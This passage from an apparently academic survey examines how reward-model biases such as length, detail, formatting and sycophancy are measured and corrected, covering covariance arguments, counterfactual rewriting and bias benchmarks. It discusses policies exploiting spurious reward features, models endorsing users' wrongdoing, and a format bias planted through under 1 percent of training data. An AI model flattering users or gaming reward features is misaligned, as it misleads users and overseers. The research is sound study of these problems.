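Partial reliance has two weaknesses. First, it controls only for the features on the list. When $r$ is 0.8, regressing the fully corrected score on detail without including length gives a coefficient of 0.18 instead of 0.5, and an unlisted feature such as technical vocabulary could distort an estimate that controls only for length. Second, partial reliance depends on the test answers whenever the score isn't linear. Lamparth and colleagues give an example in which the score includes the square of one feature. Shifting that feature's average in the test answers by 1.5 standard deviations changes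 the estimated reliance on it from 1.0 to −1.4, even though the reward model is the same.

Covariance still helps predict the effects of optimization. If the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution with the same correlation $r$, training with penalty $\beta$ raises their average detail by $\operatorname{cov}(s,D)/\beta$. Full removal would then reduce the excess detail that the policy learns to produce, even though the reward model gives detail the same weight as before. But the size of this reduction depends on the correlation. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 in the test set and 0.2 in the policy's answers. The score corrected on the test set is $0.5D-0.4L$, and its covariance with detail in the policy's answers falls from 0.60 to 0.42, a 30 percent reduction instead of the 80 percent the developer expected from the test set.

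### Why data alone do not fix the features

Another analyst could describe the same answers by their size, $U=L+D$, and their density, $V=D-L$, instead of by $L$ and $D$. These two features are uncorrelated whatever $r$ is, and the score is $0.5U$. In these terms, the reward model has one bias, toward size, and none toward density. A developer who trained against size and withheld density would have no held-out bias to test. If $L$ and $D$ are normally distributed, no amount of data on answers and scores favors one description over the other.

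*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a general limit on disentanglement, the attempt to learn from unlabeled data a representation in which each coordinate matches one underlying factor. For two or more independent factors $z$, there are infinitely many one-to-one transformations $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, while every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$. For example, $f$ can rotate two independent standard normal variables by 45 degrees. Data built from $z$ and data built from $f(z)$ have the same distribution, so a method that uses only the data cannot identify the real factors.

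The theorem covers independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It doesn't rule out success in practice, because real data may have structure that a method with the right built-in assumptions can use. But their experiments with more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets, were discouraging. Random seeds and training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

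CausalRM, the method from Yang and colleagues that works without named biases, still uses annotators' preferences as labels. It splits the reward model's internal representation into a causal part, which alone determines the score, and a non-causal part. An adversarial term in the loss removes from the non-causal part anything that predicts the annotators' choices. Length often predicts those choices, so this term encourages the model to encode length in the causal part. Another term penalizes the amount of information in the causal part and may push length out again. Neither term distinguishes spurious features that predict preferences from good features that also predict them.

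Political scientists face the same difficulty when they study how messages affect readers. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, use "latent treatment" for a feature that a researcher can change only by changing the text, such as the negativity of a campaign advertisement. Randomly assigning advertisements to people isn't enough to isolate the effect of negativity, because negative advertisements may differ from the rest in other ways. In one invented example, 25 percent of negative advertisements focus on policy, compared with 67 percent of the rest, and this focus raises turnout. Negativity actually lowers turnout by 8 percentage points, but a simple comparison gives an estimated drop of 10.7 points. The simple comparison is reliable if the unmeasured features are independent of the measured one, or if they have no effect on the outcome.

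Neither condition can hold for every conceivable feature. Fong and Grimmer imagine a near-copy of the feature of interest that reverses the label on 20 percent of the texts in each group. The near-copy is correlated with the original and appears to affect the outcome, so it violates both conditions. Fong and Grimmer advise researchers to concentrate on conceptually distinct features. That is sensible, but the evaluator of a reward model still has to judge which concepts are distinct, as with the published lists.

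Some of their advice does apply to the borders between bias families. When one feature can occur only alongside another, a researcher can either measure and adjust for the accompanying feature or merge the two into one treatment. A researcher shouldn't adjust for a consequence of the treatment, such as the negative tone that results from a negative message. By that reasoning, the words needed to state extra facts belong to detail, and only padding belongs to length alone. Whether to hold length fixed depends on the question. To estimate the whole effect of adding detail, an evaluator should let the length grow, but to find out whether detail is a new bias for a method already trained on length, the evaluator has to keep the length constant.

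Text also has the advantage that every confounding feature is somewhere in it, so a researcher who thinks of one can measure it. In *Causal Representation Learning with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2024) try to reduce the need to think of them all. They use a generative model to estimate a "deconfounder", a summary of the text's other features, and adjust for it. Researchers still have to name the feature whose effect they want to estimate.

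Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, give assumptions under which an analyst can recover the non-spurious factors behind preferences. Their first theorem requires a surrogate, an observed variable such as length that stands for the bias. It divides the hidden factors into those that depend on the surrogate and those that don't, and recovers the independent group if the surrogate affects the dependent group strongly enough. Choosing the surrogate amounts to naming the bias. When the surrogate is length, detail is also treated as spurious because the two are correlated. At best, the part of detail unrelated to length would survive, much as it does under full removal.

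Their second theorem does without a surrogate and relies on disagreement between annotators. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of some subset of the hidden factors. If one annotator responds to factors 1 to 4 and another to factors 3 to 5, the method looks for the shared factors, 3 and 4. The main conditions are:

- Every annotator responds to all the non-spurious factors.
- No spurious factor influences every annotator.
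- The annotators' weights vary enough, taken together, to cover all the factors.

The second condition is doubtful for the biases that matter most. If all the annotators lean toward longer answers, length will count as non-spurious. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that nothing distinguishes a spurious factor that all annotators share from a genuine one. Their experiments use the surrogate version, so they don't show how well the annotator version works on real preferences.

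Both theorems recover the non-spurious factors only as a group, up to any invertible mixing among them, and Ng and colleagues do not try to separate the spurious factors from one another. Even if every assumption held, the result would separate good features from spurious ones but not one family of bias from another.

### What a fixed test set cannot tell apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that benchmark measurements cannot always distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another, even if the evaluator has settled on a list of features and measures all of them.

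Their proof uses three features. Call $\phi_1$ length, $\phi_2$ confidence and $\phi_3$ quality. The score is $\phi_1+\phi_2+\phi_3$, although only $\phi_3$ matters, and the three are uncorrelated in the test set. The correction subtracts $\phi_1$. Lamparth and colleagues then keep the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and vary only the starting policy. Let $\rho_{12}$ be the correlation of length with confidence in that policy's answers, and $\rho_{13}$ the correlation of length with quality. Compared with training on the uncorrected score, training on the corrected one changes average confidence by $-\rho_{12}/\beta$ and average quality by $-\rho_{13}/\beta$. With $\delta$ a small positive number, four starting policies give four outcomes:

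| $\rho_{12}$ | $\rho_{13}$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1/2 | 0 | $+1/(2\beta)$ | Successful removal |
| 1/2 | −1/2 | $-1/(2\beta)$ | $+1/(2\beta)$ | Better answers, but another bias has shifted |
| 1/2 | $\delta$ | $-1/(2\beta)$ | $-\delta/\beta$ | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | $-1/(2\beta)$ | Overcorrection |

Every statistic computed from the test set, including accuracy, win rates and partial reliance, is identical in the four cases. This would remain true even if the evaluator knew the exact quality of every test answer or added more answers of the same kind.

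The label in the third row is slightly loose, because Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another spurious feature as redirection, and here the policy becomes less confident. The conclusion doesn't depend on this. If $\rho_{12}$ is −1/2 instead, confidence rises by $1/(2\beta)$ and quality still falls, which is substitution in the ordinary sense. The test statistics are again the same.

The theorem proves that such cases exist, not that benchmarks always mislead. It also assumes that the test answers differ from the starting policy's answers. When the test answers come from the starting policy and $\beta$ is known, an evaluator can estimate the outcome by weighting each answer in proportion to $e^{s/\beta}$. This works poorly if optimization favors answers that the starting policy rarely writes, because the sample will contain few of them.

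A companion theorem gives a sufficient test of whether a correction worked. The evaluator optimizes one policy on the original score and one on the corrected score, then compares their answers for true quality and every listed spurious feature. These comparisons suffice almost by definition, because Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by the same quantities. The test covers only listed features, so a policy could still move to a bias that nobody measured. The problem also arises in practice, as they also report a training run in which a length penalty made a policy more confident and less accurate. None of the 30 published works on bias mitigation that they surveyed reported enough to certify that a bias had been successfully removed.

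If the reward model still relies partly on the withheld feature, a lower value on the held-out benchmark is therefore evidence that the method changed how the model responds to that feature, but not that a policy trained on the corrected score will exploit it less.

Tests based on rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores, which corrections often cause. Doubling every score leaves all rankings intact but has the same effect on training as halving $\beta$. In the example with $r=0.8$, full removal shrinks the standard deviation of the score from 0.95 to 0.30. Restoring the original spread would raise the covariance with detail from 0.18 to 0.57, so the smaller spread accounts for much of the apparent gain.

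### Correlations change when a policy is optimized

The correlation $r$ is specific to a set of answers, so it can change when optimization changes the answers. For example, best-of-10 selection with the score $0.5L+0.5D$ lowers the correlation between the two features, because a short answer can win only if it is unusually detailed. If the features are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.8 among all the answers becomes 0.51 among the winners, and a correlation of 0.2 becomes −0.32.

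Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift can act differently. With normally distributed features and a linear score, the optimum shifts the features' averages but does not change their correlations. In the quadratic example from Lamparth and colleagues, where the score rises at an increasing rate with one feature, that feature's correlation with another rises from 0.30 to 0.41 under the settings they used to study changes of test set. Whether a correlation rises or falls depends on the optimization procedure and the shape of the score.

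Corrections fitted to pooled data have a related problem in real reward models. Lamparth and colleagues re-evaluated a published length calibration on five reward models. The calibration cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all the answers to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt. After calibration, the correlation within prompts was negative for all four of the stronger reward models, and for three of them it was further from zero than before. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, it was positive for all five models after calibration.

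Family borders based on correlation are unstable for the same reason. Under a rule that merges features correlated above 0.6, length and detail in the best-of-10 example would be one family before selection and two afterward. An evaluator who uses such a rule should report which answers the correlations come from and measure the correlations again on the optimized policy's answers.

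## How the features occur together in answers and preference data

How much correcting for one feature appears to affect another depends on how the two are correlated in real answers. Researchers have studied these correlations closely for length and detail, less for formatting and organization, and only indirectly for confidence and sycophancy.

### Length and detail

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) asked what a judge responds to when it prefers longer answers. They split the quality $Q$ that a judge sees in an answer $z$ to a prompt $x$ into two parts:

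$$Q(z\mid x)\propto D(z\mid x)+H(z\mid x).$$

Desirability, $D$, is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness and consistency but, by definition, not on length. Information mass, $H$, is the amount of information in the answer given the prompt, measured as conditional entropy. Repeating a sentence adds words but almost no information mass.

Hu and colleagues tested the split between desirability and information mass on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval. GPT-4 wrote the answers and judged them against its own ordinary answers. To vary desirability, they asked for biased, illogical or toxic answers with about the same information mass as ordinary ones, and these lost well over half the time. An ordinary answer pasted three times also lost more often than it won. To vary information mass, they asked for concise or detailed answers, and the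 detailed ones did best and the concise ones worst. Information mass also rose with word count, so they concluded that length affects the verdict mainly through information.

If that is right, much of what researchers call length bias is a preference for detail. But the experiments don't fully separate length from detail. Three copies of an answer are irritating in a way ordinary padding isn't, so the copying test is weak evidence about padding. Entropy also doesn't distinguish useful information from useless information. When GPT-4 filled its answers with broad, unrelated details, their information mass stayed close to that of ordinary answers, and Hu and colleagues attributed the answers' losses to low desirability. Excess detail, the kind that counts as a bias, therefore falls partly under desirability and partly under information mass.

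Hu and colleagues used the split to design AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. This controls for length but still lets the more informative answer win. Lamparth and colleagues cite the split as direct proof that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real content. This overstates the evidence, because the main experiments measured an LLM judge's verdicts instead of reward model scores, and entropy does not measure quality. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a result that supports the general idea. Bu and colleagues (2025) found that two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

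*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested two ordinary reward models on about 5,000 comparisons. Annotators had chosen the longer answer in 58 percent of them. Both models agreed with the annotators in about 81 percent of the pairs where the longer answer was chosen, but in only 57 and 48 percent of the pairs where the shorter one was. These figures imply that the models preferred the longer answer in about 65 and 69 percent of all pairs, more often than the annotators did.

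Zhao and colleagues also fitted a curve of score against length. The score rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then leveled off. A reward model that responds to detail could produce this curve if longer answers add less and less new information. A reward model that responds to length itself, but only up to a limit, could produce it too. We can't tell from the curve which explanation is right because it includes no measure of detail.

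### Formatting and organization

The best-known attempt to separate style features in unedited answers comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMSYS (2024), in *Does Style Matter?*, described a method called style control. It adds style to the Bradley-Terry model that turns votes into rankings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\Big(\theta_A-\theta_B+\sum_k \gamma_k d_k\Big).$$

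Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $d_k$ is the normalized difference between their answers in style feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on the vote. The features were answer length and the numbers of Markdown headers, bold passages and list items. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B. Arena (the site's newer name) reports that length was the dominant style factor and the Markdown effects were secondary.

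A later extension adds emoji count and emotional tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives these coefficients, with all the features entered together:

| Feature | Coefficient | Effect of one unit on the odds of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | +27% |
| Headers | 0.0290 | +3% |
| List items | 0.0201 | +2% |
| Bold | 0.0135 | +1% |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.4% |

Each coefficient, like partial reliance, holds the other listed features fixed. Suppose length increases by half a unit for each additional unit of list items. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists would be roughly $0.020+0.5\times0.238=0.14$, seven times its value with length included. An evaluator who measured only lists could mistake a length preference for a formatting preference.

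The choice of features therefore matters, and it varies between leaderboards. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) controls for length and Markdown, and also for loading time, which isn't a property of the text. Arena's *sentiment control* post acknowledges that unmeasured factors may remain, such as a link between a positive tone and a good answer.

Neither version of Arena's regression measures organization, meaning the order or grouping of points, so the coefficients for headers and lists may partly reflect voters' preference for clear organization. The regressions also describe human votes, and a reward model trained on similar votes may weight the features differently. The regression results give good reason to separate formatting from length, but they can't show whether formatting and organization belong in separate families.

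### Confidence, sycophancy and length

There is little evidence on whether confidence and sycophancy occur together. Most of it relates each to something else, such as human preference. Lamparth and colleagues summarize several such results. Annotators tend to give lower ratings to answers that express uncertainty, and agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer they prefer. In another analysis, preferred answers were both more validating and more indirect than rejected ones. This would be some evidence against the idea that sycophantic answers sound certain if indirect answers were less confident and the validating answers were also the indirect ones, but neither has to be true.

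Two features that both correlate with preference may have almost any correlation with each other. If their correlations with a third variable are $a$ and $b$, their own correlation $c$ can lie anywhere in the range

$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;\le\; c\;\le\; ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

For $a=b=0.3$, the range runs from −0.82 to 1.

Lamparth and colleagues measured confidence and sycophancy in the length-penalty experiment mentioned earlier. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 without the penalty to 0.84 with the strongest one. Over the same range, its sycophancy, measured by how often it abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, went from 58 to 60 percent, which is within the noise. So confidence can change without a detectable change in sycophancy, but this is weak evidence that the two are separate, because the rise in confidence was small and the original model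 already gave in 65 percent of the time, which left limited room for an increase.

Lamparth and colleagues provide better evidence on length and sycophancy. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault in all of them. Eight language models wrote 14,375 free-form answers, and an LLM judge marked whether each answer endorsed the poster's behavior. In a separate query, each model gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the poster was at fault.

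The analysis compares answers after allowing for differences between models and between posts:

$$\text{length}_{ip}=b_0+b_1S_{ip}+m_i+u_p+\varepsilon_{ip}.$$

$S_{ip}$ is 1 if answer $i$ to post $p$ is sycophantic and 0 otherwise, $m_i$ adjusts for the model that wrote the answer, and $u_p$ adjusts for the post. Answers that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters (about twenty words) shorter than those that did not, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 108.9 to 140.0. When $S$ instead recorded whether the model's yes-or-no verdict cleared the poster, the difference was 15 characters, with an interval that just included zero. The two measures agreed on only 72 percent of answers, compared with about 51 percent expected by chance.

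The lack of a link between length and the verdicts is less informative than the link between length and endorsement, because each verdict came from a separate query and so does not apply to the text whose length was measured. The endorsement result is observational and covers one kind of question, and endorsing answers were shorter on average for only six of the eight models. They may be shorter because agreeing takes less explanation. Lamparth and colleagues cite an exploratory finding that sycophantic answers mention the other person's point of view less often.

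Even so, the result shows that length and sycophancy don't always grow together. Flattery can still lengthen an answer, as in the "insightful question" example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, so the direction of the relationship may depend on the kind of sycophancy. That direction affects how to interpret a held-out test. Suppose a method trained against length is tested on answers like those to the Reddit posts. Discounting length would favor the shorter, more sycophantic answers. The correction could therefore explain an increase in the reward model's sycophancy, even though nobody had trained on sycophancy, but it would be unlikely to explain a decrease.

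### Chosen and rejected answers

In preference data, each feature also correlates with the annotators' choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, the training data for the four reward models they tested. When only one answer contained a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5 percent of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. These percentages cover each feature separately, so they don't show how often the structured answer was also the longer one.

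The direction of such correlations can reverse in other data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched for patterns in RewardBench 2, a newer version of the RewardBench test. A language model proposed simple patterns and wrote a line of code to check for each one. The researchers then used statistical tests to select the patterns that were associated with chosen or rejected answers in one part of the data and again in another. The table gives some results for five of the benchmark's six subsets. An odds ratio of 2 means that the pattern doubles the odds that an answer is of the kind named in the third column.

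| Subset | Pattern | Associated with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than 3 bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 |
| Focus | At least 3 bold passages | Rejected | 3.50 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 |
| Factuality | Markdown section headers | Chosen | 2.83 |
| Math | The phrase "step by step" | Chosen | 3.75 |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 |

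In the sixth subset, Precise IF, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the tests.

In Focus, 82 percent of answers with more than 300 words were rejected, compared with about 42 percent of shorter answers. Ravuru and Srivastava say their method recovered known reward model biases, but they didn't test a reward model on these data. The pattern in Focus is also the opposite of the usual bias, since the long, heavily formatted answers are the bad ones.

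This makes Focus a risky choice for a held-out test of formatting, because a reward model that had only learned to discount length would probably score better on it. On Factuality, where headers are more common in the chosen answers, a correction against formatting could lower the score even if it worked as intended. An evaluator should check how often the trained features appear in the good and bad answers in the test set before interpreting a change in accuracy.

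### What a correlation leaves open

A model can ignore a feature that is strongly correlated with the right answer. Ravuru and Srivastava showed this with BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that they trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They found ten patterns that predicted the correct label, then rewrote examples to remove the patterns and checked whether the models' predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, although both had learned from the same data.

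One of the patterns was a first sentence with a word such as "there" or "is", followed by a second sentence with "no" or "none". The odds of a contradiction were 5.4 times as high when this pattern was present. Removing it changed BERT's predictions but had no detectable effect on RoBERTa's. This shows that a correlation in the training data can't establish what a model has learned. It doesn't show which features reward models ignore, because these models are classifiers.

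A rare pattern can also have a large effect. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, introduced a significant format bias by biasing less than 1 percent of the training data. An evaluator who looked only for strong correlations across the whole data set could easily miss such a bias.

Ordinary answers also contain few pairs that set two closely correlated features against each other. Suppose that one reward model scores only length and another only detail, and that the two features are normally distributed with correlation $r$. In randomly drawn pairs of answers, the models disagree with probability

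$$\frac{\arccos r}{\pi},$$

which is 44 percent when $r$ is 0.2, 20 percent when it is 0.8 and under 5 percent when it is 0.99. Only the pairs in which the longer answer is the less detailed one can tell the two models apart. An evaluator could collect such pairs from existing data, but they may be unusual in other ways. A long answer with little detail may also be repetitive or off topic, for example, and a reward model could mark it down for that instead.

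## Changing one feature while holding the others fixed

Longer answers are rarely less detailed than shorter ones, so researchers write pairs in which they are. A counterfactual pair is two versions of one answer that are meant to differ in a single feature. If a reward model scores them differently and nothing else changed, that feature caused the difference.

Trying to write the pair also tests whether two biases are distinct. An evaluator who treats length and excess detail as separate families assumes that one can change without the other. If a careful writer can lengthen an answer without adding detail, and add detail without lengthening it, the evaluator can check how a reward model responds to each. If every attempt changes both, the evaluator can't show that a correction acted on only one of them and has little reason to treat them as separate families. But an attempt can also fail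 because of the writer, which is now usually a language model, and language models tend to change more than the instructions ask for.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, reduce this problem by rewriting every answer twice. Their protocol works as follows:

1. Take an answer $y$ that lacks the feature, for example a short answer if the feature is length.
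2. Tell a language model to add the feature and change nothing else. Call the result $y^{+}$.
3. Tell the same model to remove the feature from $y^{+}$ and change nothing else. Call the result $y^{+-}$.
4. Score the two rewrites and compute $r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{+-})$, ignoring the original.
5. Average this difference over many answers.

If the original already has the feature, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it.

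Comparing a text with a single rewrite can mislead because language models also tidy up whatever they rewrite. One film review in the experiments was full of typos and began with a vowel. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o make it begin with a consonant, which shouldn't affect its score. The score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because GPT-4o also corrected the typos. When GPT-4o changed the opening back to a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so the opening letter had no effect. Comparing only the original with the first rewrite would have made it seem that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points.

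The same thing happens with length. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers with their scores from the reward model ArmoRM. One is a carelessly typed explanation of how the controls of shooting games evolved. It scored 0.117, a longer rewrite scored 0.155, and GPT-4o's shortened version of that rewrite scored 0.147. The longer rewrite gains 0.038 points over the original but only 0.007 over the shortened version. Over all eight answers, the longer version's average advantage falls from 0.019 when an original is compared with its rewrite to 0.002 when two rewrites are compared. Eight answers are too few to measure a length bias, but they show how much the other changes made in rewriting can inflate the estimate.

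Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average under two assumptions. Let $W$ be the target feature, $Z$ the features that rewriting leaves alone, and $\xi$ the features that it may change by accident. The score must split into two parts,

$$r = f(W,Z)+g(\xi),$$

and the accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Both rewrites then have the same expected $g(\xi)$, which cancels in the subtraction.

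Typos fit the second assumption, since GPT-4o corrects them whether it is lengthening or shortening. Entangled features don't fit it, because a model that lengthens an answer often adds facts, and a model that shortens one often drops them. Suppose that a reward model gives length and detail a weight of 0.5 each, that lengthening adds one unit of length and 0.8 units of detail, and that any rewriting adds polish that raises the reward by 0.3. A single rewrite then gives an apparent length effect of $0.5+0.4+0.3=1.2$. If shortening removes the extra facts, rewriting twice cancels the polish but not the detail and gives 0.9, while the true effect of length alone is 0.5.

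The published checks on RATE could not have exposed this weakness. In one of them, RATE correctly found that length has almost no effect on a sentiment classifier's score, but detail should not affect that score either. For several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller length effects than a simple comparison of longer and shorter answers, and Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. Because of this weakness, however, a small RATE estimate could mean either that a reward model ignores both length and detail or that it rewards the added facts and penalizes the added words.

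### Five features, four reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE to test their five features, with 100 queries per feature. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy they generated queries that express an opinion, such as one calling modern art lazy, and for vagueness they used questions about research on language processing. GPT-4o wrote and rewrote all the answers. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because these required expertise.

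Let $\Delta_i$ be the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other version. Let $h_i$ be 1 if the human majority preferred the version with more of the feature and 0 otherwise. The two measures are

$$\text{Skew}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}[\Delta_i>0],\qquad \text{Miscalibration}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\big|\mathbb{1}[\Delta_i>0]-h_i\big|.$$

Skew is how often the reward model picks the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with people. The average skew of the four reward models was 89.5 percent for structure, about 61 percent for vagueness, 60.1 percent for length and 47.5 percent for jargon.

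People preferred structured answers about as often as the reward models did. If both picked the structured version 89.5 percent of the time, they would disagree on only 19 percent of pairs even if their choices were unrelated, so the observed disagreement of 15 percent is weak evidence of shared judgment. For jargon, people chose the technical version 20.9 percent of the time. Unrelated choices at the rates observed for people and reward models would conflict in about 49 percent of pairs, and the actual choices conflicted in more than half, so a reward model's choice on jargon was almost no help in predicting what people preferred.

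The human verdicts are also less reliable for some features than for others. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so it cannot fall below 67 percent. The rate for length was 71.9 percent, which implies that the three judges were unanimous on about 16 percent of the pairs with a clear majority, less than the 25 percent expected if they had voted at random. The same calculation gives 57 percent for vagueness.

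The results suggest that sycophancy is separate from the other biases. The reward models chose the longer version 26 points more often than people did and the technical version 27 points more often, but they chose the sycophantic version less often than people did. LLM judges, however, chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

### When an edit changes too much

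The similar gaps for length and jargon could come from two biases or from one. The printed length example, described earlier, makes it hard to tell because length, detail, jargon and hedging all change at once. The last three are off-target changes, meaning changes in features the edit wasn't aimed at. The text grows from 10 words to 41, adding new facts and technical phrases such as "muscular fortification", and "improves" becomes "may experience enhanced". The jargon example has a milder version of the same problem, since it grows from 9 words to 15.

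The instruction for the length edit was to make the answer longer "but change *nothing* else". No writer can follow this literally, because the extra words must have some content. A better instruction would specify what to add, such as restatements of points already in the answer.

Other edits also change more than the feature they target. The printed vague answer on language research presents its points under short labels such as "Data Utilization", while the specific answer is in ordinary prose, so a reward model that rewards structure could score the vague one higher for its layout. Bharadwaj and colleagues did control for length when testing vagueness, by asking for a specific version about as long as the vague one.

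The printed prompt for undoing the structure edit is identical to the one for removing agreeable language. This is probably a mistake in the appendix. If the experiment actually used that prompt, both versions could have kept their lists, and the 89.5 percent would not measure a preference for structure.

### Building the pairs in JudgeBiasBench

For each of its twelve types of bias, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* drew 500 pairs of answers with a human preference from an existing collection. For the seven types that concern wording and appearance, Gemini-2.0-Flash rewrote both answers, weakening the feature in the preferred answer and adding it to the other. For gender and race, the researchers put a statement of identity before the preferred answer and changed nothing else.

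Two safeguards limit unwanted changes. First, for every type except length, the researchers selected only original pairs in which the worse answer was at most 2.0 times as long as the better one. This cap does not limit what the rewriting added, and pairs within it can still differ greatly in length. Second, a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, judged each edited pair, and the researchers kept the pair only if the verdict matched the human preference.

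This filter removes edits that reverse which answer is better. In one discarded pair, the user had written "I want to argue with you". The formatting edit turned the worse reply into a well-organized guide to debating, which was more useful than the reply that had originally been better. An edit that improved the worse answer without making it the better one would have passed. Two human annotators later checked 100 of the retained pairs and found that 95 had the intended feature and 97 kept the original order of quality. They did not check whether the edit had also changed other features on the list.

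The benchmark's own examples suggest that some edits changed more than the intended feature. The example for length opens with "After detailed examination", and the example for beauty adds the words "After careful calculation" along with bold type and a heading. A reward model that responds only to such phrases would appear to have both a length bias and a beauty bias.

The score for each type is the Bias Sensitivity Rate, the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong after the edit:

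$$\text{BSR}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i^{\text{orig}}=y_i \,\wedge\, \hat y_i^{\text{bias}}\neq y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i^{\text{orig}}=y_i]}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the human preference, and $\hat y_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $\hat y_i^{\text{bias}}$ are the judge's verdicts before and after the edit. The table gives the rates, in percent, for three of the seven reward models.

| Type | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | GRM-Llama3-8B |
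|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 15.5 | 38.2 | 21.4 |
| Authority | 3.6 | 6.3 | 12.4 |
| Beauty | 20.4 | 35.2 | 50.2 |
| Assertiveness | 6.3 | 20.7 | 28.1 |
| Sycophancy | 13.7 | 19.8 | 16.6 |
| Sentiment | 4.7 | 8.6 | 12.4 |
| Concreteness | 7.9 | 18.9 | 26.8 |
| Gender | 15.2 | 32.5 | 22.4 |
| Race | 21.1 | 39.3 | 20.3 |
| All nine | 11.4 | 23.3 | 23.0 |

The rate overstates bias because it counts verdicts that go from right to wrong but not those that go from wrong to right. For the Skywork model, 288 verdicts went from right to wrong and 243 went the other way, so its accuracy fell only from 83.0 to 81.5 percent, although its rate is 11.4 percent. Much of that rate may reflect verdicts that would flip under almost any rewriting. For the Llama model, the counts were 588 and 161, which is a much clearer sign of bias.

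### Do the scores support separate families?

Differences between bias types within one reward model are weak evidence because the benchmark has no common unit for the strength of its edits. The Llama model has a rate of 38.2 percent for length and 6.3 percent for authority, but the gap may only mean that adding a citation was a milder edit than making the text much longer.

Comparing two reward models on the same edits avoids this problem. The Llama and GRM models have almost the same overall rate, but the Llama model is 17 points more susceptible to length and the GRM model is 15 points more susceptible to beauty. If the models differed only in their general level of weakness, the weaker one should do worse on both. Each gap is more than three times its standard error, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain it, although choosing the most contrasting pair of the seven models favors large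 gaps. This is fairly good evidence that reward models can respond to length and formatting separately.

The evidence for the other entangled pairs is weaker. The two models' ranking also reverses between length and concreteness, the type closest to detail, but the concreteness gap is only 8 points. The ranking reverses between assertiveness and sycophancy too, but the 3-point sycophancy gap is within the noise.

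Models that are susceptible to one type of bias are often susceptible to others, but not to all. Across the seven reward models, susceptibility to length bias has a rank correlation of 0.86 with susceptibility to gender bias and 0.82 with race bias, but only 0.25 with beauty bias. The two high correlations are probably due to the three models from the RB2 series, which have the highest rates for length, gender and race. Grouping biases by their correlation across models therefore requires many models with different origins.

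### Crossing the features

A single edit can't separate two features that tend to move together. A crossed design can, because it includes every combination. For length and detail, this means four versions of an answer. Write $s_{LD}$ for the score, where $L$ is 1 for the long versions and $D$ is 1 for the detailed ones. Then

$$\text{length effect}=\tfrac12\big[(s_{10}-s_{00})+(s_{11}-s_{01})\big],$$
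$$\text{detail effect}=\tfrac12\big[(s_{01}-s_{00})+(s_{11}-s_{10})\big],$$
$$\text{interaction}=s_{11}-s_{10}-s_{01}+s_{00}.$$

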